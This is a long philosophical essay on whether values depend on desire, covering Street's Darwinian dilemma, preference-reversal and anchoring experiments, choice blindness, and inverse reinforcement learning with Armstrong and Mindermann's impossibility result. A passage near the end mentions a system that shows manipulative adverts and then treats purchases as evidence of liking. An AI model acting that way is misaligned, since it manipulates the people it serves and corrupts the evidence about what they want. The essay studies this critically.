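Pain seems to be the easiest case for a realist, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks what the realist means by pain. If he means a kind of sensation that somebody could enjoy, we can imagine a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug and comes to like the feeling. The patient still has reasons to let the leg heal, but it is hard to believe that the feeling itself gives him one. If the realist means a sensation that the sufferer wants to stop, then its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude. I think a realist can accept this second answer and say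 that a person's attitude makes her sensation a pain, but that the standard by which pain is bad holds whatever anyone thinks. He would still have to explain how natural selection led people to that standard.

### A third factor

Street writes that realists who think natural selection led us towards the truth have "no other way to go" but to say that it favoured us for recognising truths. Several realists have tried another way, suggesting that some third factor may link what we value with what is valuable. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good sign of rain, although neither causes the other, because low air pressure explains both.

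Enoch proposed in 2010 that the third factor is the goodness of survival. Natural selection favours attitudes that help creatures survive and reproduce. If survival is generally good, creatures shaped this way will tend to value things that really are good, even though the truth of their judgements played no part in producing them. Reflection can then correct the remaining errors, because it starts from judgements that are roughly right.

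Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism against Street's dilemma. He argues that realists can accept one horn if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and the other if that claim is false. If he is right, Street's argument raises no new problem for realists.

Street objects that this sort of reply assumes what is in question. People shaped by natural selection would believe that survival was good whether or not it was. Suppose some intelligent insects care about their own survival only so far as it helps the colony. They could argue that service to the colony is the highest good, that natural selection made them value it, and that their values are therefore reliable. Their argument would be just as good as Enoch's. So the third factor shows how our values could be both evolved and true, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether ours are better than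 the insects'.

A realist can reply that we can't check our eyesight without using our eyes either. But we have to suppose that there were fires to explain why seeing them was useful. A stronger reply would be that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response along these lines, that the argument would also count against realism about reasons for *belief*. Street says in a note that she thinks it does. If so, whether fossils give anyone a reason to believe in evolution ultimately depends on people's attitudes. Many philosophers who could accept her account of Helen's evenings would find this much harder to accept.

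### What deliberation takes for granted

According to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of replies to Parfit, he argued that nothing matters if there are no objective normative truths. Street and Blackburn can reply that things matter to people, and that it was never clear what further kind of mattering anyone wanted.

Enoch argues that people want more whenever they deliberate. Physicists believe in electrons because they can't explain what they observe without them. Enoch thinks this is a good reason because explaining the world is a project that people can't rationally give up, and they are entitled to believe in whatever such a project requires. He thinks the same is true of deciding what to do.

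Helen can just pick between two identical tins of soup, but when she deliberates about whether to have a child, she tries to get the answer right. If she became convinced there was no right answer, she would have nothing left to deliberate about. Enoch concludes that deliberation requires truths about what people have reason to do, and that we are entitled to believe in these truths, just as we are entitled to believe in electrons. He thinks they can't depend on Helen's desires, because she isn't asking what she wants.

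Deliberating does seem to differ from picking. But Street can also give Helen something to get right, namely what follows from everything she values, which she may be far from working out. Enoch can reply that Helen thinks about the child and the life they would have together, not about her own attitudes. That is true, but the right answer could still depend on her attitudes. The right move in chess depends on rules that people invented, even though a player looking for it doesn't think about those people.

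The comparison with electrons is also doubtful. A walker lost in a forest may have to assume that some path leads out, since otherwise walking would be pointless. That gives her a good reason to walk, but it isn't evidence that there is a path. Enoch would say that physicists are in the same position, because they have to assume that the world has explanations. But experiments could have counted against the theory of electrons, whereas nothing that happens while Helen deliberates could count against the existence of independent values. She would deliberate in the same way in either of Hare's two worlds, so she can't tell from her deliberating which one she lives in.

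## Experiments on whether people have stable preferences

A theorist who bases standards on Helen's desires needs those desires to be fairly definite. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people's desires are that definite. Suppose Helen chooses television over reading when a friend asks her to pick one, but names a higher price for an evening of reading when he asks what each is worth to her. The theorist would then have to decide which answer to use.

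### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often give conflicting answers about which of two bets they prefer. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the risky bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 for the safe one (0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1) and $3.94 for the risky one (0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2).

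In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. A student with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the one he chose. Yet 127 of the students asked more for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

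The students rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose, and the ratings averaged about three out of four whether or not they later reversed, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Careless slips don't explain them either. In 42.5 per cent of cases a student chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one, while the opposite reversal happened in only 3.1 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that slips alone should have produced the two kinds of reversal about equally often.

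Their own explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it to allow for everything else. They don't lower it enough, so their price for a one-in-three chance of $16 is much too high. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly. One student said he assessed the risky bet differently when he wasn't comparing it with anything.

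The effect was weaker in a second experiment, in which students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. In a third, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed at least once, and the experimenter then tried to talk them out of it. Six soon changed an answer, and three changed only after hearing how someone could use their answers as a money pump, like the dealer with the stamp collector. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

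Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet over the risky one three times. His final prices were 550 points for the risky bet and 400 for the safe one. If he acted on all his answers, he would buy the risky bet for 550, swap it for the safe one and sell that for 400. This would leave him 150 points poorer with neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his prices and his choices.

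Economists suspected that the psychologists' methods caused the reversals. Two of them, David Grether and Charles Plott, repeated the experiment with a modified method in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but the reversals persisted (Collins and James, 2015). In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that would lose them money on average.

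People could still have preferences about bets despite these results. A student might always rank the safe bet higher when he chooses and the risky bet higher when he sets prices. He would then have two conflicting rankings, each of which could be complete, transitive and constant. Defining preferences by choices doesn't by itself justify ignoring the prices, because naming a price at which one really will sell is also a choice.

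### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people have a definite idea of how much they want something even when they know exactly what it is. They used *anchoring*, people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number they have just considered.

In the first experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They each wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might have to buy one of them. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued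 the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a wine with a high rating above one with a lower rating.

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. They suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose a student would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one, and her number is 25. Because $25 falls within both ranges, she could say yes or no to either wine at that price. If she says yes to the average wine, she will also say yes to the rare one, and then name prices above $25 for both, with the rare wine higher. With a different number, she could still have priced the rare wine higher, but with both prices around $12.

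The students might have taken the number as a hint about what the products cost in shops. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50. The participants then set their own prices for listening to longer and shorter stretches. The 50-cent group asked for 59.6 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 39.8. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, by similar proportions. The gap between them didn't close over nine rounds, even as they became familiar with the noise.

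Perhaps people know how unpleasant the noise is and are only unsure how to put a dollar figure on it. Some results support this. In another experiment, the anchor changed the prices people gave but had no detectable effect on how they ranked the noise against other nuisances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off.

But the last experiment didn't use money. After tasting a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, 59 people considered whether they would rather drink a medium-sized glass of it or listen to the noise, which would last one minute for half of them and three minutes for the others. They then compared different amounts of the drink with different lengths of noise. On average, the one-minute group would listen to up to 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group up to 162 seconds. So given a choice between the drink and two minutes of noise, a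 typical member of the first group would have taken the drink and a typical member of the second the noise.

This matters more for the present question than the price of keyboards, because the anchor seems to have changed which of two experiences people would choose. Helen is also comparing different kinds of things, reading and television. She may be quite sure that she prefers a good novel to a bad one and two episodes to one, but have no settled view about how many episodes are as good as a chapter.

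*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same three researchers, is named after the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends to pay to whitewash a fence. It suggests that people may not even know whether a familiar activity is pleasant. The 2003 experiments don't support that stronger claim, since people in every group treated the noise as something to avoid.

### How well the anchoring results have held up

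Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) found a weaker effect in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, which repeated the experiment in which people priced the noise after considering 10 or 50 cents. People who had considered 50 cents asked for 28.6 per cent more than those who had considered 10. This was about half the original difference, and a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.253).

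Maniadis and colleagues also argued that readers should be cautious about first reports of surprising effects. Suppose researchers test 100 surprising ideas, of which ten are true. If their experiments are large enough to detect a true effect four times in five, they will find eight of the ten. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, they will also get four or five false alarms from the other ninety. If the experiments are so small that they detect a true effect only one time in five, they will find only two of the ten, and the false alarms will outnumber the real discoveries.

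The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied on their blog, Data Colada, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013). They pointed out that the new experiment was too imprecise to tell a sizeable effect from none. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to push them down, and rounding to the nearest five cents would have hidden small differences. They also reported successful replications of the social security experiment, including one Simonsohn runs every year with his students. Their reply seems a fair answer to the claim that the effect had failed to replicate, but it doesn't show that the effect is as large as Ariely and colleagues first found.

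In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary anchor numbers only weakly affected the prices people put on ordinary goods and lotteries. A 2021 meta-analysis of such studies, by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides, found a moderate average effect that varied a good deal between studies.

Problems with Ariely's other papers are a further reason to rely on other people's experiments. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* reports that a 2002 paper on procrastination was the second of his papers to be retracted, after a 2012 paper on dishonesty, and that two others have received expressions of concern. In *An Update* (August 2026), Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data behind the procrastination paper. The paper on coherent arbitrariness is not one of these four. Simonsohn and his colleagues had earlier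 checked the pattern of p-values in that paper and concluded that selective reporting was an unlikely explanation for it. But such a check isn't designed to catch false data, which can produce a very convincing pattern.

Arbitrary numbers probably do affect the prices people state, though less than the keyboard figures suggest, and the effect varies widely between settings. The evidence for preference reversals is stronger, because economists who doubted them found them too.

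### Practice and incentives

Plott, who had helped to confirm the reversals, later proposed a way to reconcile them with stable preferences. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996), people have consistent preferences but have to discover them. They act on impulse when a task is unfamiliar. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students had probably never sold a bet before, so on this view their first prices are poor evidence of what they wanted.

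This is the economists' version of the view that worth is discovered, except that Helen would discover her own preference. It also suits anyone who hopes to build standards from desire, since practice might partly replace the ideal adviser that philosophers ask us to imagine.

Some of the evidence supports Plott. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback in and outside markets, and Collins and James report that the study succeeded in making reversals less common. However, Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in its auctions adjusted their prices in response to the market price. A trader who sees that others are asking 400 points for a bet and lowers her own price from 550 may have found out what the bet is worth to her, or she may just have copied them.

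We can tell these apart by giving people different starting values and seeing whether practice brings them to the same one. Ariely and colleagues did this with the noise. They divided 53 students into eight groups, gave some groups an anchor of 10 cents and others an anchor of a dollar, and had the members of each group bid against one another for nine rounds. Bids moved closer together within seven of the eight groups, but not between groups with different anchors. The average bid for a minute of noise was 67 cents in the low-anchor groups and $2.11 in the high-anchor groups. An observer who saw only one group would have concluded that its members were discovering the true price of the noise.

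Plott's defenders could say that nine rounds is too few. That may be right, but they would need to say in advance how many rounds are enough, because otherwise they could explain away any result. The hypothesis also applies best to choices that people make often. Helen has had thousands of evenings to find out how much she likes television, but she can have a first child only once.

### Reasons for choices that nobody made

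The students who reversed their preferences had made both of the choices they defended, but the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found that people will also defend choices they never made. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

In an experiment published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and said which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Most people didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the photograph they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

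A 2012 experiment used the same idea with moral opinions. The experimenters asked 160 people how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime. A hidden flap on the questionnaire then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the person's ratings unchanged. When the experimenters asked people to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

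These people may still have had opinions. A person may slightly prefer one face, forget which it was, and trust the experimenter not to cheat. This explanation fits moral opinions less well, but people may have mild opinions about surveillance and know good arguments on both sides. Those who had agreed or disagreed more strongly were more likely to notice the change. So the experiments seem to show that people can be unreliable in reporting their own opinions, especially weakly held ones.

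These experiments do cause some trouble for Taylor's account of articulation. Helen settled on "television never asks anything of me" because it fit her sense of what was wrong, but the man who liked earrings presumably also felt that his explanation fit. If a friend had told Helen that she had always preferred television, she might have explained that equally well. Taylor therefore can't rely only on her feeling that she has got it right, though he can point to checks that don't depend on her words, such as what she does on other evenings and what her friends remember.

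### From unstable preferences to standards

Consistent choices are weak evidence that a person had a ranking before she chose. The student who priced the average wine above $25 and the rare wine even higher was consistent because she remembered her first answer. Ariely and colleagues observe that someone who accepted transitivity and remembered all her past choices would never make an intransitive choice, even if her first choice was arbitrary.

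A population can look orderly even if nobody in it is trying to be consistent. Ariely and colleagues credit Gary Becker with pointing this out in 1962. Suppose each person in a crowd has £10 and buys a random number of tickets, up to as many as she can afford. If tickets cost £1, people buy between none and ten, and about five on average. If the price rises to £2, they can buy at most five, and the average falls to two and a half. The crowd buys less when the price goes up, just as it would if its members had weighed tickets against money.

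Ariely and colleagues conclude that we have to distinguish the preferences people reveal from their true ones, since a price that depends on a social security number can't reveal a true preference "in any meaningful sense of the term". Someone who grounds worth in idealised preferences will agree and will want to remove the number's influence, as the students surely would too. But removing the anchor doesn't necessarily uncover a true price. People who priced the noise with no anchor asked for 43.9 cents on average. If each of them began with a range of acceptable prices, something else, such as the last thing she had bought, determined which price she gave, and there is no reason to think that these prices showed what the noise was really worth to them.

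The desire theorist could rely on the ranges instead. He would say that the student prefers the rare wine to the average one, and either wine to $4, but that there is no fact about whether she prefers the rare wine to $25. This gives a ranking with gaps, like the one that two improved Helens agreed on. The response is reasonable, but if Helen's preferences about reading and television have similar gaps, he can't use those preferences to say which is more worthwhile, even though she thinks she knows.

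None of this helps the realist much. People's wants shift with the wording of a question, but this doesn't show that something steadier lies behind them. People may make up both their wants and their standards as they go along. The moral experiment is especially awkward for realists, because they think people's moral opinions respond to something, yet many participants didn't notice when theirs had been reversed. A realist can answer that people are often careless even about questions that have a right answer, as when children give different answers to the same sum on different days. But we know from arithmetic that the sum has only one right answer, so the example doesn't show that inconsistent answers are evidence of a right one.

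Mackie's followers and constructivists can also accept the experiments. But Street would test Helen's view of reading against her other judgements, and the results make it more likely that some of those judgements are unsettled and that what survives the test depends on which of them someone brings up first.

### Whether values are steadier

A critic could object that these experiments concern noise, wine and strangers' faces, which few people care deeply about. People's desires about honesty, family or freedom may be much more stable, and a philosopher would want to base standards of worth on those.

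Psychologists test whether people's values are stable by asking them the same questions years apart. They often use questionnaires based on the work of Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence. In 2016 Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley reported that the values of nearly 4,000 adults in New Zealand were highly stable over three years. In the same year Michele Vecchione and colleagues reported that the values of a smaller group of young Italians were fairly stable over eight years, even though they were at an age when people leave home and start work.

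These studies usually measure stability by whether people keep their places relative to one another. If Helen cares more about learning than most people at thirty, and still does at thirty-three, she counts as stable. But if everyone in the study came to care much less about adventure, and by the same amount, adventure would still count as perfectly stable, even though many people might now rank it below security after once ranking it above. Researchers therefore also look at changes in the average.

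A more serious problem is that these studies and the anchoring experiments test different things. The questionnaires repeat the same question in the same words to test whether the answer changes over time. Ariely and colleagues compared answers given at almost the same time, but changed something that shouldn't matter. Someone could pass the first test and fail the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, for example, might have chosen the safe bet and priced the risky one higher every year. The two sets of results therefore don't show that values are more stable than consumer preferences. The experiment with the reversed questionnaire comes closer to a fair comparison, since it tested moral opinions much as the earlier one tested preferences for faces, and it found that many of those opinions were unstable too.

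The questions about values are also very general. A person may say for thirty years that helping others matters more to her than being rich, and still have no definite view about how much of her salary to give away. If a charity's form suggests £50 she may give £40, and if it suggests £10 she may give £12. Her ranking of values would be stable, like the students' preference for the keyboard over the trackball, even though the amount she gave was as easy to shift as the price. This may be the most likely pattern, but to test it researchers would have to track the same people's values and donations while varying the amount the form suggests.

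## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about values

A researcher who tracked donations in this way would be inferring what people value from what they do. Some computer scientists want machines to do the same. A machine that planned Helen's week would have to take account of what she cares about. She couldn't write all of it down, but the machine could try to infer it from what she does every day.

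### Working backwards from choices

In *reinforcement learning*, a programmer gives a machine a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action the machine might take in each situation. The machine looks, largely by trial and error, for a *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns a high total reward over time. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

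Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed three algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought scientists could use such methods to model how people and animals learn, and engineers could give the inferred rewards to a machine that had to do the same job as the person it had observed. A machine that only copied the person might fail when conditions changed, just as a learner driver who had memorised every turn of her instructor's wheel would be lost when roadworks blocked the usual route. A learner who knew that the instructor was trying to get to the station could find another way.

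Ng and Russell assumed that the person's behaviour was the best possible by her own reward function. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every action earns zero, anything she does is as good as the alternatives. They suggested choosing a reward function by which her behaviour does much better than the alternatives. This excludes the function that is zero everywhere, but it is only a rule of thumb, since she may have been choosing between things that mattered to her about equally.

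For some purposes a machine doesn't need the right reward function. Suppose the value of Helen's week is a weighted sum of the hours she spends reading, watching television and sleeping. A machine that spent the same number of hours on each would get the same total, whatever the weights were. Pieter Abbeel and Ng proved a general version of this in 2004. The machine could therefore imitate Helen perfectly without being able to tell whether she would be better off watching less television.

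### Seven evenings in ten

If Helen always chose the option with the higher reward, and the rewards never changed, she would do the same thing every evening. In fact she watches television on seven evenings in ten and reads on the other three. Researchers often deal with this by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always:

*P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))*

Here P(a) is the probability that Helen chooses option a, U(a) is what a is worth to her, and β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random. As β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

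With two options, the odds of choosing television over reading are exp(β × (U(television) − U(reading))). Helen's odds are seven to three, and the natural logarithm of 7/3 is about 0.85. So television is worth about 0.85 more to her than reading if β is 1, and about 0.42 more if β is 2, but it is worth more in both cases.

Now suppose that television tempts Helen. The remote control is next to the sofa and the next episode starts automatically, which adds 2 to the pull of television without making the evening worth any more to her. Then 0.85 = U(television) + 2 − U(reading), so reading is worth 1.15 more to her than television. The accounts with and without temptation both predict that she watches television seven evenings in ten. Observing her for another thousand evenings would give a more accurate estimate of the log-odds, but would not show how much of it was due to temptation.

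Choices made in advance might help. Suppose that on some mornings, when television doesn't tempt her, Helen also decides what she will do that evening. If reading is worth 1.15 more to her, she should choose it on about 76 in 100 of these mornings. If television is worth 0.85 more and temptation plays no part, she should choose reading on only about 30.

If Helen chooses television on 70 evenings in 100 when she decides at night, but reading on 76 in 100 when she decides in the morning, it looks as if she gives in to temptation at night. But she would make the same choices if television really were worth 0.85 more to her and, at breakfast, liking to think of herself as a reader added 2 to the pull of reading. To choose between these explanations, the observer has to decide whether Helen makes her mistakes at night or in the morning.

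### Asking which is better

Companies that train language models use a similar method, but they usually ask people to compare two answers to the same question instead of observing their daily lives. Lecturers at Stanford teach students that people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one. The programmer then looks for a reward function r that makes the comparisons likely, usually with the formula

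*P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))*

This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with β set to 1. The programmer can then use the reward function to train the language model to give answers that score well. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes the assumption behind most such systems, that a machine behaving in line with people's preferences will also behave in line with their values.

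But the numbers for Helen's evenings could apply here too. If people choose a confident answer over a cautious one seven times in ten, the confident answer scores 0.85 higher. If a confident tone adds 2 to an answer's appeal without making it any better, the cautious answer was better by 1.15, and the programmer is training the model to sound sure of itself. He can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the confident answer scored higher because it was better or because of its tone.

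### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They separate a person's reward function from her *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so he has nothing more to learn by watching her.

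Even this observer can't work out what she wants. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the policy anyway. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers add up to ten, the first could be any number.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any behaviour whatever:

| Reward function | Planner | What this would mean for Helen |
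|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and produces what she actually does | She wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Chooses the highest immediate reward | She never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Chooses the lowest immediate reward | She always does what she least wants |

They call these pairs degenerate. All three correctly predict how Helen spends her evenings, and nobody would believe any of them.

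If a machine acts for Helen without knowing which pair is right, it may do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function consistent with all her behaviour.

Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help in choosing between pairs of planner and reward function. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Helen's behaviour has 10,000 lines. Any pair that fits her behaviour can't take many fewer than 10,000 lines to describe, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. But we can describe each degenerate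 pair by adding a few lines to that program, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

We can also reverse any sensible pair by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and making the planner aim for the lowest reward. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a Helen who usually manages to do what she values from one who values the opposite and almost always fails.

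The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right pair was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. This seems fair, since nobody could design the special language without already knowing which pair was right. They also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and find that these don't solve the problem.

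Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, though they argue for this without proving it. A full description of someone's biases would have to specify how much each bias affects each choice, such as how far an arbitrary number moves the price the person puts on wine and how far it moves the price they put on chocolates. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when the questions come in a different order. The argument is plausible, but even if the sensible pair were exactly as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it.

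### What people assume about each other

Yet people work out what their friends want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An observer uses these to judge what counts as a mistake in someone's choices, and can't infer them from the choices themselves.

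Some of these assumptions are hard to doubt. We can reject the last pair in the table if we assume that people don't systematically aim for what they least want, and the pair that makes Helen infallible if we assume that people sometimes fail to get what they want. But we can't use either assumption to determine whether she makes her mistakes at night or in the morning. We need a more specific assumption for that, such as that people judge better when they are rested, and her flatmate, who thinks evenings are for relaxing, might not accept it.

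Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a related difficulty for machines, which is that learning means correcting oneself by some measure of error. A chess program can learn to value its queen because it has winning as a measure. To learn to value something other than winning for its own sake, it would need a further measure, and that would be its real goal. A programmer might therefore give a machine the fixed goal of doing what people would find most rewarding, and let it learn what that is. But the machine would still need a way to tell good guesses about what Helen would find rewarding from bad ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that accurately predicting her behaviour isn't enough.

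### A limit on inference

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's point that we can't infer what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. I think this is slightly misleading. If Helen wants to read, that is a fact about her, just as it is a fact that she watches television. Their theorem is about inferring what she wants from what she does, not about whether what she wants is worthwhile.

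The theorem doesn't show that values are independent of desire. A man whose bathroom scales read 70 kilos can't work out his weight if he has no idea how inaccurate they are, but he still has a weight. Likewise, Helen may have quite definite desires that nobody could infer from her behaviour. Someone who builds standards of worth from her desires can accept the theorem and say only that we need other ways of finding out what she desires.

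The observer needs a normative assumption to identify Helen's desires, and a follower of Taylor might reply that standards must therefore come first. But Helen does not need that assumption herself, since she could want to read without having any theory of her own mistakes. The observer's assumption may also be only about her psychology, for example that autoplay makes her watch more than she wants to, and not about whether reading is better than television.

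The theorem is a bigger problem for someone who, like Samuelson, defines preferences by choices. He has to either accept the pair according to which Helen never makes a mistake or add something that isn't in the choices.

Helen also tells her friend that reading is better, and at midnight she complains that she has wasted another evening. Petersen counts people's reports about themselves as fallible evidence of what they find rewarding. But talking is behaviour too, so the theorem applies to it. Helen might just want to say the words "reading is better". To learn anything from her words, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say about what they care about.

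Ordinary conversation depends on that assumption, which is much safer than one about whether Helen is more reliable at night or in the morning. The experiments with switched photographs and questionnaires showed that it has exceptions, and regret can mislead us too, as with the man who regrets time spent with his children. But a machine could give less weight to opinions that people hold weakly and more to those they repeat in different words over several years.

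Known biases can also narrow the possibilities. Most people agree that the last digits of a social security number shouldn't affect what they pay for a keyboard. This is a normative assumption, but the buyers themselves accept it, so a machine that corrected for the number would be doing what they wanted. People would probably agree less about tiredness, since some think the preferences they have when tired are just as genuine as the ones they have when rested.

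It might also help to know how a person reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, so she will win unless Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and judges from the odds that she will win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants him to win, and judges from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, but both explain the call. If we could see that she had worked out the odds and called because they favoured her, we would know that she wanted the money.

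But we would have to know which part of what went on in her head was an estimate of the odds. With a computer program, we might go by the variable names, though the programmer could have chosen misleading ones. Brains don't have such names. We could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but then, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we would be relying on normative assumptions again. We can still use such evidence, but we have to interpret her brain, her words and her choices together, with some assumptions about how they are connected.

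### Recent attempts to identify rewards

Researchers have kept looking for conditions under which behaviour does determine a reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports one that van der Laan and colleagues published in 2026. The observer can identify the reward exactly if he knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation.

Knowing which option is worth zero lets the observer work out the values of the others only if he already has the right model of how Helen chooses. Suppose she can also scroll through her phone, which he knows is worth zero to her, and in 100 evenings she watches television on 63, reads on 27 and scrolls on 10. If β is 1 and nothing tempts her, television is worth ln(63/10) ≈ 1.84 and reading ln(27/10) ≈ 0.99, so he has a value for each option as well as the difference between them. But if temptation adds 2 to the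 pull of both screens, television is still worth 1.84, while reading is worth 2.99.

That requirement is demanding. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that if the model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward function is almost always wrong too. The paper proposes training a machine on examples to infer rewards from imperfect behaviour, without telling it in advance what mistakes to expect. This could work well for robots whose goals the programmers chose. To use it on Helen, though, researchers would need examples of people whose real goals they already knew, and they would have to rely on normative assumptions to get those examples.

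Behaviour can sometimes show that a model of it is wrong. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), researchers simulated a driver with limited attention and recorded 100 of his journeys. They then tried to explain the journeys as those of a driver who noticed everything but had unusual goals. They could adjust his rewards, how noisily he chose, how often he acted at random and how much he cared about the future. In one simple scenario, no combination of these settings matched what he did.

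This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow a reward function to depend on anything. With that much freedom, the researchers could have explained the driver's behaviour by a reward for making exactly the turns he made. They got a useful result because they allowed only a limited range of goals. Those limits are normative assumptions too, but sensible ones, since few drivers want to brake late for a traffic cone. It is harder to say which goals to exclude when Helen watches television.

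### What Twitter users said they wanted

A machine can also change the behaviour it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then takes their purchases as evidence that they really like the product. Social media companies face a version of this problem, because they choose what people see and then use the reactions to decide what to show next.

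Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter (now X) showed people what they said they wanted. Its algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

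The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed on average from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers about the most recent tweets varied.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about her political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether she wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
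| Whether she wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the most recent tweets, which suggests that the algorithm gave them what they wanted. But by users' own account, it was only slightly better overall than showing the newest tweets first, and slightly worse for political tweets. Neither difference is easily explained by chance (p = 0.022 and p = 0.005, respectively).

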